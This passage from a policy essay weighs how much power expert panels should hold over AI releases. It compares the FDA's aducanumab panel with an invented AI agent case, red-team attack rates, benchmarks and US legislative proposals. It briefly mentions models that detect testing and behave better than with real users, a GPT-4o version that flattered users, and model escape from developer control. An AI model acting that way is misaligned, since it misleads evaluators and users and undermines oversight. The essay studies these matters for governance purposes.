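Two outside teams attack the safeguards using the same method. One team gets working attack code in 2 of 200 attempts, and the other in 30 of 200. The company argues that the second team was unusually skilled. It asks a panel of eleven whether the tests satisfy the first rule. Ten vote no and one is uncertain.

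Three weeks later, the company releases the agent under the second rule. The company relies on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, on which the agent refused 99% of harmful requests. The company never asked the panel about the benchmark, and customers get the same agent the panel considered.

| Weight of the vote | Aducanumab | The invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The FDA approves the drug, as it did | The company releases the agent, and outsiders may never hear of the vote |
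| Published reply | The FDA explains why it trusts plaque despite ENGAGE, and probably approves | The company explains why the benchmark outweighs 30 successful attacks, and customers can judge its answer |
| Suspension | The FDA asks the panel about plaque, then decides | The company shows the panel the benchmark, perhaps hires a third team, then decides |
| Veto | Depends on whether it covers the drug or only the question about EMERGE | No release, unless the company can pass off a retrained agent as a new product |

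A published reply to the panel would add more public information for AI deployments than for drug approvals, because the FDA already publishes its reviews of new drugs, while an AI company may publish nothing.

Suspension works only if it applies to the agent itself. If it applied to the first rule, the company could avoid it by using the second. It also needs a time limit, because otherwise anyone who can delay the second review has a veto.

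### The case for more weight

A developer profits from an early release, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, makes this argument and cites a report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests before a launch. Some in the industry have resisted even voluntary checks. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who was the president's AI adviser until March, led a late push against an executive order on voluntary vetting of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the scheme.

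But people also set advice aside when they have no financial stake. The FDA did not stand to profit from sales of aducanumab, and its officials still preferred their own reading of the data. An AI developer's conflict of interest is a good reason to give the deployment decision to someone else, but that could be a regulator whose panel is only advisory, like the FDA's.

Public trust is a second argument. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This poll is poor evidence about trust in AI developers, since some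 of those voters may have been thinking of data centers' effect on their electricity bills.

The reaction to aducanumab suggests that a panel whose advice a developer can ignore without explanation may harm public trust more than having no panel. This is a reason for developers to publish a reply to the panel's advice. It is a weaker reason to give the panel a veto, because the public might trust a panel that is wrong.

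The best argument for giving an expert panel more say is that some releases are irreversible. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, amount to a single computer file. *Certified Safe* explains that anyone who obtains the file is in much the same position as if they had trained the model. A company can't recall weights it has published, whereas OpenAI could withdraw within days a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

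Opponents answer that delay also does irreversible harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding up a leading model could slow progress across the whole economy and do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease. Some of that harm would be permanent. During a month's suspension, for example, a patient might die whom doctors could have saved with the model's help. But most of the benefits would only arrive a month late, while dangerous weights would stay in circulation for good once released. Suspension would be much less useful if equally capable weights were already public.

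### The case for less weight

There may not be enough independent experts to fill a panel. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Many academics who remain depend on companies for the computing power they need for their research.

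A panel needs only about a dozen people, and they don't all have to build AI models. Much of the value of the aducanumab panel came from its biostatisticians, who could judge the evidence without having developed an Alzheimer's drug. Getting access is harder than finding qualified members, because independent members can't check a company's tests without using the model and seeing the results.

Speed is another consideration. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). According to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, Hinton said that convincing the FDA a drug is safe costs around a billion dollars, and that such procedures were the minimum for AI. An AI analyst in the same article objects that a drug takes ten years to go from the laboratory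 to patients, while a model is out of date within six months.

This is a strong objection to drug-style trials but a weaker one to a panel. Most of the ten years is spent discovering and testing the drug, and the FDA can call a panel with 15 days' notice. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day suspension uses up a sixth of that time and a 60-day one a third. That would be a noticeable loss for a company, but it would happen only when the company's panel had voted no.

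In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) expects mandatory government vetting to do little for security and to harm innovation and competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that large companies can survive a delay that would ruin a start-up. Restricting suspension to the most capable models would reduce this harm, because few companies can afford to build them.

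*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that regulation need not sacrifice innovation, and cites drug review reforms that began in 1992, when a law required drugmakers to pay fees towards the FDA's reviews. The AI Now Institute warns that this arrangement gives the industry leverage over its regulator, so an AI agency that used industry fees to speed up its reviews might lose some independence.

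The most serious objection to giving an expert panel a veto is that there is no agreed standard of proof. In the summer of 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic shut the models down because it could not enforce the ban. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) writes that nobody knows what made such models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks it is better than the export-control ban, because it at least requires published reasons and allows an appeal.

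*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer agree on a list of requirements, with a test for each, while the model is still in training. Fixing the list before the results come in would have stopped the invented company from changing the rules after it lost the vote. But the paper concedes that the list would be hard to complete because AI's risks are so new, citing Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter's *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

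Even without a complete standard, a panel can usefully judge whether a developer's tests support the developer's claims. That judgment is a good enough basis for asking for more evidence, but not for refusing a release permanently.

Expert panels are unelected, and their members lose little if they wrongly block a useful product. Recording their votes and reasons makes them somewhat more accountable, but a veto would still let eleven people keep a system from millions who want it. If the panel could only suspend a deployment, the final decision would stay with a company or an official whom others can sue, dismiss or vote out.

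### What a lopsided vote is worth

A ten-to-nothing vote is weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations. The members read the same papers and hear one another's arguments before they vote, so their mistakes aren't independent.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Treat each member's judgement as the truth plus an error. Suppose that everyone's error has the same variance, *v*, and that any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* judgements then has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent judgements would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

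*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Eleven members whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5 count as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 11/6, or about 1.8, independent members.

| Correlation between errors | Effective votes, 11 members | Effective votes, 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If each member is right 70% of the time, eleven independent no votes would be about 11,000 times as likely when the evidence is inadequate as when it is adequate. For two independent no votes, the ratio would be only about five to one.

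Enlarging the panel barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. Reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, however, doubles the effective number for a panel of eleven. An organiser might achieve this by choosing members from different fields, giving them separate briefing papers and collecting written opinions before the discussion.

The formula assumes that all members are equally reliable and that every pair's errors are equally correlated, which is never quite true. It describes the average of numerical estimates, so it fits a yes-or-no vote only roughly. A unanimous vote doesn't necessarily mean that members' errors are correlated, because they may all agree when the evidence is plain. The 0.5 is an illustration, and the true figure for the aducanumab panel is unknown.

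The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero, so it doesn't account for a known bias in the material the members read. The aducanumab panel voted no despite a briefing document that leaned towards approval, so the figure of 1.8 understates the strength of its ten no votes as evidence.

The same discount applies to agreement among the developer's managers. They share an employer and a financial interest as well as the same test results, so their agreement may be even weaker evidence than the panel's. A lopsided vote is therefore a poor reason to give a panel a veto, but the fact that its members share information doesn't justify preferring the developer's view.

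### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommended learning from the FDA, partly because the agency follows a product from before its design until after it goes on sale. A year later, the AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, and its report was more cautious, calling an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor".

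Drugs are tested in randomised trials, and AI developers can run these too, as OpenAI did when it tested its GPT-4o update on some users. But the worst harms from AI may be rare, and some will come from people trying to cause them. Randomised trials are poor at detecting either kind of harm because they compare averages.

Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests and gets no dangerous answers. If the tests were a random sample of real use, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Over 100 million conversations, that would be 100,000 dangerous answers. But the tests aren't a random sample, because attackers look for weak points.

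The AI Now Institute also points out that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. It thinks FDA-style review works best for specific applications. A panel could judge a tool for reading chest scans against a clear purpose, so its vote would deserve more weight than a vote on a general chatbot.

The FDA can also refuse a drug, while no US body licenses AI models. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 expressly does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The export controls on Anthropic showed that the government can still stop a model, though not through a regular process.

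This difference is a reason to give AI panels more weight than the FDA's. When the FDA overrules its panel, the agency's own reviewers have still examined the drug, and doctors and insurers can still decline to prescribe or pay for it. An AI developer that overrules its panel may face no other outside check. Patients can also refuse a drug, while job applicants often can't refuse the software an employer uses to screen applications.

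AI models change after release, and to some extent drugs can too, although the AI Now Institute calls a drug "a fixed object". According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), drugmakers in Britain and the EU can make minor changes to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but need approval for major ones. The paper suggests that major modifications to an AI model might need fresh approval too. A panel's vote could work the same way if it applied to one version of a model and a rule set out which changes required another vote.

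*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that the model is the right thing to regulate, partly because companies now improve existing models so much through further training, and favours regulating the companies instead. Under this approach, an expert panel would review a developer's procedures instead of each release. That would save time on routine updates, but a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model.

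### Is a benchmark like a surrogate endpoint?

In the invented case, the 99% refusal rate is a quick substitute for an outcome that is slower and harder to observe, as plaque was for aducanumab. Both measures can improve while the outcome people care about does not.

Plaque levels and benchmark scores also need outside evidence to connect them to the real outcome. Trials that measure both plaque and patients' decline provide this for plaque. For a benchmark, it would come from comparing many released models to see whether those with better scores caused less harm in use. The panel would be asked whether a good score is reasonably likely to predict safe use, a question much like the one the FDA never asked its committee about plaque.

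The comparison fails in one important respect, because a developer can train a model on questions like those in the benchmark. This raises the score but may not make the model any safer in other situations. Biogen could not train patients to get better results on their brain scans. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better then than they would with real users.

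A surrogate endpoint also usually predicts an average benefit, while an AI model's safety often depends on the worst case. For example, if a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The AI developer has one advantage, which is that evidence from actual use can arrive within days, as it did after the GPT-4o update. Relying on a benchmark is therefore safer when the harm would be visible and the company could withdraw the model. Otherwise a benchmark is usually a weaker stand-in than plaque was, and the panel should have a chance to say so before the release.

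### Proposals for an American approval system

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines, but the technology industry and other White House officials pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The executive order issued in June made testing voluntary. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues for that kind of collaboration between government and industry. Hatheway had argued in May that reviewing a model isn't meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences.

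Congress could probably go further. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that requiring approval for AI models would be constitutional, and takes the regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear power as examples. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would require federal approval for high-risk AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

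The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, comes closest to suspension. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to models covered by the act before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

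That deadline is a sensible protection against endless delay. But the bill would suspend every covered release, even if no expert had objected. An intelligence agency would also do the reviewing, so the public might learn much less about its reasons than it did about the aducanumab panel's.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would leave the decision to halt an AI model to a federal judge rather than to expert evaluators. Outside evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of certain kinds to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only the department could ask a judge to halt the model. The judge could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths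 or serious injuries.

Having a judge decide addresses the worry about unaccountable experts. But Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas the FDA puts it on the drugmaker. In the invented example, the panel found that the company hadn't shown its agent to be safe. That finding alone wouldn't show a risk of $1 billion in damage, so under Anthropic's draft the company could release the agent.
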